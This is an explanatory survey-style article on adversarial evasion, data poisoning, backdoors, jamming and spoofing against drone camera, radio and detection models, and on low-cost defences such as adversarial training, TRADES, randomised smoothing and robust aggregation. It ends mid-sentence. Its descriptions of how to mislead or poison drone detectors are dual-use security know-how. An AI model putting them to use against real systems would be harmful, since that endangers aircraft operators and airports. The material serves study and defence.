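# Adversarial manipulation and data poisoning of drone sensing and radio links, and low-cost defences

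## How drones sense, communicate and learn, and where an attacker can interfere

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft without a pilot on board. A person steers it by radio, its own software steers it, or both do. Small drones inspect power lines, deliver blood and vaccines, and follow people for film crews and police forces. Many interpret their camera footage with machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from training examples. Airports and power plants use similar models on the ground to detect unauthorised drones.

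An attacker can disrupt or imitate the radio signals a drone depends on without using machine learning. An attacker can also exploit the drone's learned model by altering its inputs or training examples. The standard vocabulary for attacks on learned models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues set out NIST's current taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) and trace the modern form of the problem to 2013, when two research groups independently found a systematic way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it.

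Small drones are hard to protect. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) defines them as weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and notes that limits on size, weight and power rule out many conventional security measures. A defence that needs a second computer or an array of antennas may work well but be too large, heavy or power-hungry for a small drone.

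### An inspection drone in flight

*Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (2026) describes a fairly typical drone, which its builders flew at a real high-voltage transmission tower. It carried one camera for finding insulators, another on a stabilised mount for the inspection pictures, a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light), a satellite-navigation receiver and a small flight controller. The insulator detector belonged to the YOLO family, neural networks that draw labelled boxes around objects in an image. Fogged lenses and poor light lowered its performance on the real images even without an attack, so laboratory results that start from a nearly perfect detector may not reflect field conditions.

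The flight controller needs an estimate of the aircraft's motion before it can use camera images. This one ran PX4, an open-source autopilot. PX4's *Sensor Hardware & Setup* lists four sensors as the minimum: an accelerometer, a gyroscope for orientation, a magnetometer for heading and a barometer for altitude. The autopilot combines their readings to estimate the vehicle's state. Every automatic flight mode also needs a source of position, usually a satellite receiver. A downward-facing camera with a distance sensor can also estimate velocity, and can replace the satellite receiver where no signal is available.

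Microphones are optional, and they suit search and rescue better than power-line work. *DroneAudioset* (2025) is a collection of recordings for finding people by sound, made with 17 microphones placed around drones. One complete array with its mounting plate weighed 270 grams, which each of the drones could lift. The rotors are much closer to such microphones than any person calling for help.

A drone receives commands over a control link and sends back telemetry, such as its position and battery level, often with video. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most of this traffic uses the same unlicensed bands as Wi-Fi, while some flights beyond the operator's sight use cellular connections. In the United States, drones also broadcast their identity, position, velocity and altitude under a scheme called Remote ID. Civil satellite navigation signals are unencrypted, and Sharifi and colleagues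 report that most small drones rely solely on the US Global Positioning System (GPS) to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home.

Learned models increasingly run on the aircraft. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026) describes infrastructure inspection moving from sending images to a remote server towards interpreting them during flight. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) reports running its landing-pad detector on a compact onboard computer because a cloud service would have added delay and made the landing depend on a wireless connection. Running models onboard removes the server link as a point of attack, but it also leaves less of the small processor's capacity for defences.

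The consequences of a model's error depend on how the system uses its output. An insulator detector that misses an insulator leaves a gap in the inspection record, but a similar error in a drone that follows a person can move the aircraft. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the control of such a drone as two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the aircraft stable. In the outer loop, a tracking model compares each new camera frame with a reference image of the target and proposes boxes, each with a centre, width, height and confidence score. The software selects the box with the highest score, then turns the drone to keep that box in the middle of the frame and flies it forward or back to keep the box at its original size.

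The drone thus uses box size as a proxy for distance. When the box shrinks, the drone flies forward, which is correct if the person has walked away but brings it too close if the box shrank for some other reason. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe this spread of errors from perception to planning to control as the main difference between attacking an autonomous machine and attacking a standalone image classifier.

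### A ground station that detects drones

Systems that detect drones also rely on sensors and learned models, and the person with a motive to mislead those models may well be the drone's pilot. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys detectors that use visible-light cameras, infrared cameras, microphones, radar and radio receivers. A camera can show what sort of aircraft is approaching, but weather and darkness hamper it. A microphone is cheap and works at night, but its range is short and it works best without wind. A radio receiver picks up the drone's control and video signals even when a building hides the aircraft, but it cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing.

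Drone classifiers can score very highly on recorded data. On DroneRF, a public set of radio recordings, the first neural-network classifiers reached 99.7% accuracy in 2019 at deciding whether a drone was present, but only 46.8% when sorting recordings into ten classes of drone and flight mode. By 2023 another method had reached 99.51% on the ten-class task. Dong and colleagues caution against comparing such figures between datasets. The open datasets also contain few examples of jamming or of drones trying to stay hidden, they note, so high scores on DroneRF are evidence of how well these methods recognise cooperative drones.

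### From signal to model input

A neural network takes arrays of numbers as input, and an attacker who wants to mislead it has to change those numbers. A camera converts the light reaching its sensor into a grid of red, green and blue brightness values. Anything in view affects those values, so an attacker can change them by placing a printed pattern in the scene.

Radio takes more steps. A software-defined radio, a receiver that leaves most signal processing to software, measures the incoming wave many millions of times a second and stores each measurement as a complex number that holds its strength and phase. A common next step is to turn the recording into a spectrogram, an image of energy by time and frequency. The software cuts the recording into short windows, multiplies each by a smooth curve $w$ that fades out at the edges, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits the window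 into its component frequencies. For window number $t$ and frequency number $k$ the result is

$$S[k,t]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x[n+tH]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

where $x$ is the recording, $N$ the number of samples in a window and $H$ the step from one window to the next. The software takes the magnitude of each $S[k,t]$ and converts it to decibels. Each window becomes one column of the image. A drone's transmissions appear as bright blocks, whose width gives their duration and whose height gives the band of frequencies they occupy.

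Once the radio signal has been converted to a spectrogram, detecting a drone becomes an object-detection task on images. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) scaled the decibel values to between 0 and 1, copied the grey image into the red, green and blue channels, and trained ordinary image detectors on the result. The radio detector therefore has the known weaknesses of image detectors. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) reports accuracies above 95% for spectrogram methods but proposes an alternative for embedded equipment, where the Fourier step is computationally demanding.

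Sound is processed in much the same way. A microphone records air pressure many thousands of times a second, and software computes a spectrogram from the recording. Many sound classifiers then merge the spectrogram's frequency rows into bands that widen with pitch, roughly as human hearing does, to produce a mel-spectrogram. One system in the survey by Dong and colleagues classified drones from short four-channel mel-spectrograms with 98.0% accuracy.

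An intrusion detector classifies traffic or telemetry as normal or hostile. For network traffic, it works from a list of features, such as packet sizes and the intervals between packets. Not every list is possible, because a packet count cannot be negative and a total has to match its parts. Vassilev and colleagues report that attack methods developed for images often produce lists that no real traffic could generate.

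Radio attacks are also harder to carry out over the air than on stored data. Software can change any pixel of a stored spectrogram, but a transmitter has limited power and bandwidth, and its signal picks up echoes, timing errors and frequency shifts on the way to the receiver. An attack that works on a stored spectrogram therefore shows that the model is vulnerable, but it is only weak evidence that a deployed receiver is.

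### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors, jamming and spoofing

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself, so that it gives a wrong output. Gazit and colleagues computed an additional transmission that made spectrogram detectors miss a particular type of drone while still detecting others. Attacks on camera images usually use an adversarial patch, a bounded visible pattern optimised to mislead a vision model.

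Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the updates used in training so that the resulting model is worse or behaves as the attacker wants. For example, if an inspection company retrains its insulator detector every month on pictures from recent flights, and somebody labels some of the cracked insulators as sound, the next model will tend to pass cracked insulators. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on the data from attacks on the model's parameters, which they call model poisoning. Model poisoning mostly concerns federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in updates. They also single out clean-label poisoning, where the attacker can contribute examples but cannot control the labels. This is realistic wherever a company collects data from outside and labels it in-house.

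A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a ground station's camera model might recognise drones reliably in every acceptance test yet ignore any drone that bears a certain marking. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. They are also the hardest to detect with ordinary testing, because the test images do not contain the trigger.

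Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with interference. For satellite navigation, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines it as emissions that prevent a receiver from acquiring and tracking satellite signals without mimicking those signals. Jamming a control link leaves the drone without commands, and it then hovers, returns home or lands, depending on its configuration.

Spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. A drone with a spoofed satellite receiver may fly steadily to the wrong place. According to the FAA's definition, reprinted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the effects can be delayed and can persist after the false signal has stopped. *Foundational PNT Profile*, a NIST draft on positioning and timing services by Brule, Grayson and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two types of spoofing. Measurement spoofing distorts the arrival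 time or frequency that the receiver measures, while data spoofing feeds it incorrect digital content.

There is a simple way to tell whether an attack exploits a learned model. Imagine replacing the model with a hand-written rule or an attentive human. Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation would work just as well, since the receiver fails before any learned model becomes involved. A patch that hides a car from a neural network would probably not hide it from a person. Poisoning and backdoors lose their meaning altogether, because nothing is being trained. (Mud on the lens fails this test in an instructive way: it defeats the network and the person alike, and nobody would call it adversarial machine learning.)

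Evasion by radio is the case most easily confused with jamming, since both put extra energy into the air. To tell them apart, Gazit and colleagues added random noise at the same strength as their computed signal. The noise had almost no effect on detection, so the signal's particular structure must have caused the failures. Without such a control, readers cannot tell which of the two a radio study measured. The distinction also matters for defence, because authenticating a satellite signal does not protect against a printed pattern, and a receiver that has lost its signal gets no help from robust training, which exposes a model to manipulated inputs while it learns.

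### Goal, knowledge, access and timing

To claim that an attack works is to claim that it works for somebody in a certain position. A threat model describes that position.

Vassilev and colleagues recognise three kinds of attacker goal: to make a system unavailable, to make it produce the output the attacker wants, and to extract private information. An attacker who floods a ground station with false alarms until its operators switch it off wants to make it unavailable, while a pilot who wants the station to miss one drone is trying to control its output.

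An attacker may know all of the model's internals (white-box), some of them (grey-box) or none of them (black-box). Xie and colleagues assume a white-box attacker because a person could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. The stronger reason for studying white-box attacks is that they show the worst case. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they will face. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them; one group circumvented 13 defences.

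An attacker without access to the model can build a substitute, compute an attack against it, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. The attacker can also query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs. For image classifiers, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, assuming a service that returns an output each time. That figure may not apply to a drone, because an outsider can only infer its outputs from how it flies.

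An attacker may have access to the scene in front of a camera, the radio spectrum, the training images, the labels or the source code. In Gazit and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls their own drone's transmissions but not those of other drones nearby. Xie and colleagues assume the attacker can place something in view of a drone that is tracking from within about 20 metres. The attacker can also collect practice videos beforehand, which need not show the person or place involved in the eventual attack.

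Attacks can target a model during training or after deployment. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), which concerns network intrusion detectors, also distinguishes attacks computed in one step from those the attacker refines over many iterations. For a moving aircraft, it also matters how long the manipulation has to last, since fooling a tracker for one frame is very different from fooling it for ten seconds.

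### Measures of success and failure

Object detectors can draw wrong boxes and miss real objects, so describing their accuracy usually takes two numbers. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a scene contains 120 drones and a detector draws 100 boxes, 90 of them correct, its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.75. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Researchers measure this overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5.

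A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection. Lowering this threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector and near 0 for a useless one. Mean average precision averages this over several classes of object.

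The missed-detection rate needs a fixed threshold:

$$\text{missed-detection rate}=\frac{\text{number of signals missed}}{\text{total number of signals}}$$

The missed-detection rate is easier to obtain in a physical trial. Gazit and colleagues used average precision for recordings, where they had exact boxes, and the missed-detection rate for over-the-air transmissions, where they did not, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. A missed-detection rate also means little without its baseline, which in their trials ranged from 0.2% to 9.6% for the target drone when there was no attack. The measure ignores false alarms, so a station that constantly reported a drone would have a missed-detection rate of zero.

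Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the stated goal, so it depends on how a study defines an attempt and the goal. Success might mean a changed label on a single image in one study and a drone that came within reach of a net in another. Some researchers exclude inputs that the model already got wrong, which is reasonable but changes the denominator.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has manipulated. A drop in clean accuracy shows how much a defence worsens performance when there is no attack, which is the normal condition for most drones. Vassilev and colleagues report that robust training usually causes such a drop.

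Gazit and colleagues' results on recorded data show how these measures and the threat model work together. The figures are average precision for one type of drone across five detectors.

| What the attacker knew | Average precision for the target drone |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| White-box: the detector's own parameters | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Grey-box: a substitute with the same architecture and different training data | 0.35 to 0.62 |
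| Black-box: substitutes with other architectures only | 0.33 to 0.64 |

The attack almost eliminated detection when the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors (white-box). Without that knowledge (black-box), the detectors kept roughly a third to two thirds of their normal performance. The white-box results alone would overstate what an outsider could do, although a detector at 0.33 in the black-box results is still a poor detector.

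### What each kind of evidence can show

Operators mainly need to know whether a manipulation endangers a working system. The kinds of evidence on this vary considerably in strength, and the table lists them from least to most direct.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A limit that holds for every change within a stated set | Whether real interference stays within that set |
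| Recorded data | How far a model's output shifts when someone edits its input in software | Whether a printer, loudspeaker or radio could produce the edit |
| Laboratory transmission or printing | That the manipulation survives a real channel and a real sensor | Distance, weather, movement and the aircraft's reaction |
| Closed-loop flight | That the manipulation changes where a drone goes | How often it would work with other drones and at other sites |
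| Field report | That interference occurred in actual use | Often, which mechanism caused it |

An attack that works in the laboratory may not work in flight. In flight, as in a closed-loop test, the model's output steers the drone and so changes what it senses next. A pattern that works at ten metres has to keep working at eight and at five, and from whatever angle the drone has moved to. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on trackers for ignoring this feedback. The feedback can strengthen an attack, because an error may grow as the drone acts on it, or weaken it, because the drone may fly out of the region where the manipulation has any effect.

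Over-the-air tests also have limits. Gazit and colleagues transmitted real signals to a real receiver, which few had done before. However, they tested in an office, with drones that were switched on but idle, at fixed distances of three to seven metres. Their results are good evidence that the effect survives transmission, but little evidence about a drone approaching an airport.

Most of the literature falls in the upper rows of the table. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 158 concerned computer vision in general and 79 concerned autonomous systems, of which drones are only one kind.

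Field reports come from real use, but they are often worse than a modest laboratory trial at identifying causes, since investigators can seldom tell from a crashed drone whether its receiver, tracker or battery failed first. They can, however, correct researchers' assumptions about how attackers work. In a case from outside aviation that Vassilev and colleagues cite, analysts examined 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than computing optimised perturbations.

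## What theory says about perturbed inputs, poisoned data and robust training

Random noise barely affected the drone detectors that Gazit and colleagues attacked, but a computed signal of the same strength made the detectors miss the target drone. A much simpler detector shows why the effects differ so much.

### Why small, aligned changes add up

Suppose a detector multiplies each of its $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the products to get a score:

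$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

The detector reports a drone when the score passes a threshold. Suppose an attacker adds a change $\eta_i$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each input. The score moves by $\sum w_i\eta_i$. This movement is largest when every term has the same sign, so the attacker gives each $\eta_i$ size $\varepsilon$ and the sign of its weight. The score then moves by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$.

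A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size and $\varepsilon$ is also 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each pixel then contributes 0.0001, and the aligned change moves the score by 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is $0.0001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. The aligned change therefore has a hundred times the effect, although both changes alter every pixel by the same amount. This ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so it doubles for an image with four times as many pixels.

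This is the core of the explanation for adversarial examples that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They pointed out that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. However, a sum over many inputs can respond strongly to them. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an aligned change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

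A nonlinear neural network can be treated as linear close to a given input. The gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) then takes the place of the weights of a linear model, because it shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input number. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes each input number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The method worked on many networks, and they took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

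That last inference is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The calculation for the linear detector still holds, and aligned changes still do far more damage than random ones. But a single step along the gradient can miss the worst change by a wide margin, which became a serious problem for training methods designed to use little compute.

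The linear detector is also vulnerable to an attacker who controls only a small area of the image. Changing 200 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each, all in the direction that favours the attacker, moves the score by $200\times0.01\times0.5$, which is again 1.0. A defence designed for faint changes across the whole image may therefore give no protection against a strong change in one corner.

### Training against the worst case

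Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss low. Robust optimisation looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss low:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the data distribution and $L$ the loss. The perturbation set $S$ contains every change the attacker may make. Most work on images lets the attacker change each input number by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated adversarial training this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and traced the formulation back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

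The formula is useful because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. If the worst-case loss is small for an input, no change in $S$ will fool the model on that input, however the attacker finds that change. There is no guarantee for changes outside $S$.

With the linear detector, one can solve the inner problem exactly. The worst change lowers the correct score by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, so training has to leave a margin of at least that much, 1.0 in the example. No such formula exists for a neural network, so training has to search for a bad perturbation. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in $S$, moves every input number one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any number that has left $S$ back to the edge:

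$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_k+a\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_k,\,y)\big)$$

where $a$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ the operation that brings the perturbation back into $S$. After $K$ such steps, the training algorithm updates $\theta$ on the perturbed example as if it were ordinary data. It repeats the search for every batch, because a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

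Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that this training lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true worst perturbation. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss, and the researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would find anything much worse. This is good evidence that the training lowers the worst-case loss, but it does not rule out a few isolated, far worse perturbations that gradients do not lead to.

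Their results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, have been a reference point ever since. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly.

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much computation as an ordinary training update. The model update that follows the PGD steps needs one more of each. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. In the paper's comparison, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step training took 5,418, about seven times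 as long.

None of this work happens in flight. The finished network has the same number of parameters and processes each frame once, so its speed, memory use and power consumption on the drone stay the same. This is the strongest argument for adversarial training on a small aircraft.

Adversarial training may require a larger network, because a model that has to separate whole neighbourhoods of inputs needs a more complicated decision boundary than one that only has to separate the inputs themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Adversarial training does not increase the computation needed to run a given network, but a larger network uses more power in flight.

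### Cheaper training and how it fails

Training with one-step perturbations instead of seven-step ones reduces the compute to about that of two ordinary training runs. For years, however, networks trained this way resisted one-step attacks but had almost no protection against PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the success of one-step training depended on where each search started. When the search started from the clean image, the CIFAR-10 network scored 85% on clean images and 0% against PGD. Starting from a random point in the perturbation set raised robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) to 44%, close to what multi-step training achieved. Doubling the step size brought it back to 0%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting, since the model had learned to resist only the attack used in training.

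Shafahi and colleagues also saved time, by using each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the input. Their method processes the same batch several times in a row. Training took 785 minutes and gave a robust accuracy of 46.8%, slightly better than the seven-step model's 45.8%.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that random starts and "free" training can also end in catastrophic overfitting, and that stopping early leaves a worse model. The paper's remedy keeps gradients aligned across the perturbation set, but it needs a second round of differentiation, which uses up part of the computation that fast training saves.

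In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) suggest that training goes wrong because a model trained on perturbations of a single size can lower its loss at exactly that distance from the clean image while staying vulnerable to smaller changes. When they tested a collapsed model with one-step attacks of various sizes, some smaller changes fooled it where larger ones failed. Their method therefore varies the step size according to how sharply the loss surface curves.

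The collapse is also hard to notice. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's parameters every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from a running average of the parameters to the collapsed parameters. The loss changed by at most 7.5% along the path, while robustness fell by about three quarters, so minimising the loss would do little to reverse the collapse. A weak test can also mislead, because accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% in the collapsed model.

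The running average stayed robust, so Pan resets the parameters to it whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. The resulting models scored 50.45% against a strong set of attacks, about the same as the best multi-step method in the comparison (50.49%), and took about half as long to train. Only four runs support the CIFAR-10 figure, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53% after four runs without a collapse. In one run without the reset, the held-out check showed no problem even though the model had lost all robustness on the test images.

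Whether the shortcut is worth the trouble depends on how often somebody retrains the model. A drone maker who trains one small detector a year can afford the multi-step version. An operator who retrains every week saves more, but then has to test every new model with a strong multi-step attack, because neither clean accuracy nor the training loss would reveal a collapse. (Multi-step training has a milder problem of its own, in which robustness declines gradually late in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this with the sudden drop to near zero in the fast methods.)

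### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Some loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unavoidable when making a classifier robust to attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which the inputs lie along a line divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$, and the correct label alternates from one strip to the next. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move any point by $\varepsilon$ can push it into the next strip, so the error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is no better than guessing on clean inputs, but its error stays at 50% under attack.

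They split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The first part counts inputs that the model gets wrong anyway. The second counts inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can carry them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

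where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the output on a clean input and the output on its worst perturbed version, whether or not either is correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. As they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy climbed from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

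The more robust of the two models loses 9.6 points on clean inputs and gains 24.1 on manipulated ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only when an attacker has manipulated more than about 28% of the inputs. Very few drones are attacked that often, so an operator would have reason to choose it only if the consequences of an attack were much worse than those of an ordinary mistake. That is plausible for a model that steers the aircraft, but much less so for one that sorts inspection pictures afterwards.

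The trade-off also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues made the same change of weight on handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point, probably, they suggest, because the task is easier. In terms of the strip example, the digits lie much further apart than $\varepsilon$. A distant drone and a distant bird may differ in a handful of pixels, so a detector that has to tell them apart is likely to lose more clean accuracy.

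More data can reduce the accuracy lost to robust training. The second term of TRADES does not use the correct label, so training can also use unlabelled images, and drone operators tend to have hours of unlabelled video. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that uses an ordinarily trained model's predictions as labels for the extra images and penalises changes in prediction under perturbation for both labelled and unlabelled images.

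### Randomised smoothing

A model that has resisted every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomised smoothing can prove, for an individual input, that no change below a certain size will alter the model's output. The extra computation this requires runs on the drone instead of the training computer.

The method adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class comes up with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is more than one half, the answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

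$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with $p$, which is linear with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length $r$ lowers its top-class probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. Because such a classifier could exist, no better guarantee is possible from $p$ alone. The proof needs no assumptions about the underlying network, so the method works with networks of any size.

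But a radius of 0.32 is small. On pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows a single value to change by about 82 of 255 steps, or a thousand values by less than three steps each. In the linear example, the faint change to all 10,000 pixels has a length of 1.0, and the change of 0.5 to 200 pixels has a length of 7.1. Both exceed the radius, and the second is more than twenty times as large. Covering the second change with the same $p$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.5. That noise would be several times stronger than the entire brightness range, and no classifier could recognise anything through it. A certificate against patches needs a different perturbation set that limits how many pixels may change but lets each of them change freely.

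The guarantee reduces accuracy even at modest radii. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the model that Cohen and colleagues chose for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of clean images and provably robust on 49%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that other kinds of noise produce guarantees of other shapes, and also notes a series of negative results about the method.

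Computing time is the larger obstacle on a drone. The classifier has to estimate a safe lower limit for $p$ from many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Returning an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, or fewer than seven images a second. With so few copies the method also gave no answer for 12% of the images, and an attacker can raise that share. More copies would help, but even 100 copies per frame would require 3,000 network passes a second for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

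One could still certify recorded images on the ground before a model goes into service. That would measure how sensitive the model is to small changes but would not certify the images the camera captures in flight, because each certificate applies to one particular input.

### Robustness to a different mix of data

Adversarial training and smoothing both protect single inputs. Drones also fail when the whole mix of inputs shifts, for example when an operator trains a detector in summer and flies it in winter. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses this by letting the adversary choose the distribution:

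$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

$P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $Q$ is any distribution within a distance $\rho$ of it. $W$ is often the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. Adversarial training lets each example move by at most $\varepsilon$, whereas $\rho$ limits only the average, so the adversary may leave 99 images alone and move the hundredth by $100\rho$.

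It looks impossible to search over all distributions, but under mild conditions the inner problem has an equivalent form that needs no such search:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $c$ is the distance between two inputs, and the labels stay fixed. The hard limit has become a price $\gamma$ for every unit of distance. In practice, one fixes $\gamma$ and searches for $x'$ with gradient steps, so the method costs about as much as adversarial training and likewise adds nothing in flight.

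A simpler version divides the training data into known groups and minimises the loss of the worst group. Suppose 90% of the images show clear weather and 10% show fog. Detector A is wrong on 2% of the clear images and 30% of the foggy ones, an average of 4.8%. Detector B is wrong on 5% and 12%, an average of 5.7%. Ordinary training selects A and the group method selects B. Most operators who fly in fog would probably choose B too. However, the method only works for conditions that someone has labelled.

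The method gives most weight to the examples with the highest loss, and mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss. If an attacker can contribute training data, training may therefore concentrate on the examples the attacker supplied.

### Averaging when some contributors are hostile

Suppose twenty drones take part in federated learning. Each sends the server a number for how far to move one parameter, and the server averages the numbers. Nineteen honest drones send 1, and a hostile one sends −39. The average is $(19-39)/20=-1$, so one drone has reversed the direction of training. It could have produced any other average by sending a different number. If the server used the median instead, the result would still be 1.

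A trimmed mean gives the same protection by discarding a fixed share of the values at each end and averaging the rest. If the server drops the highest and lowest of the twenty values, it removes the −39 and one honest 1, and the other eighteen average to 1. Real updates contain many numbers, and the server applies the median or trimmed mean to each separately. Either method takes little more computation than an average, and all of it happens on the server.

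Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules for "Byzantine" machines, which may send anything at all, know everyone's data and work together. With $m$ machines that each hold $n$ examples, and a hostile share $\alpha$, they proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

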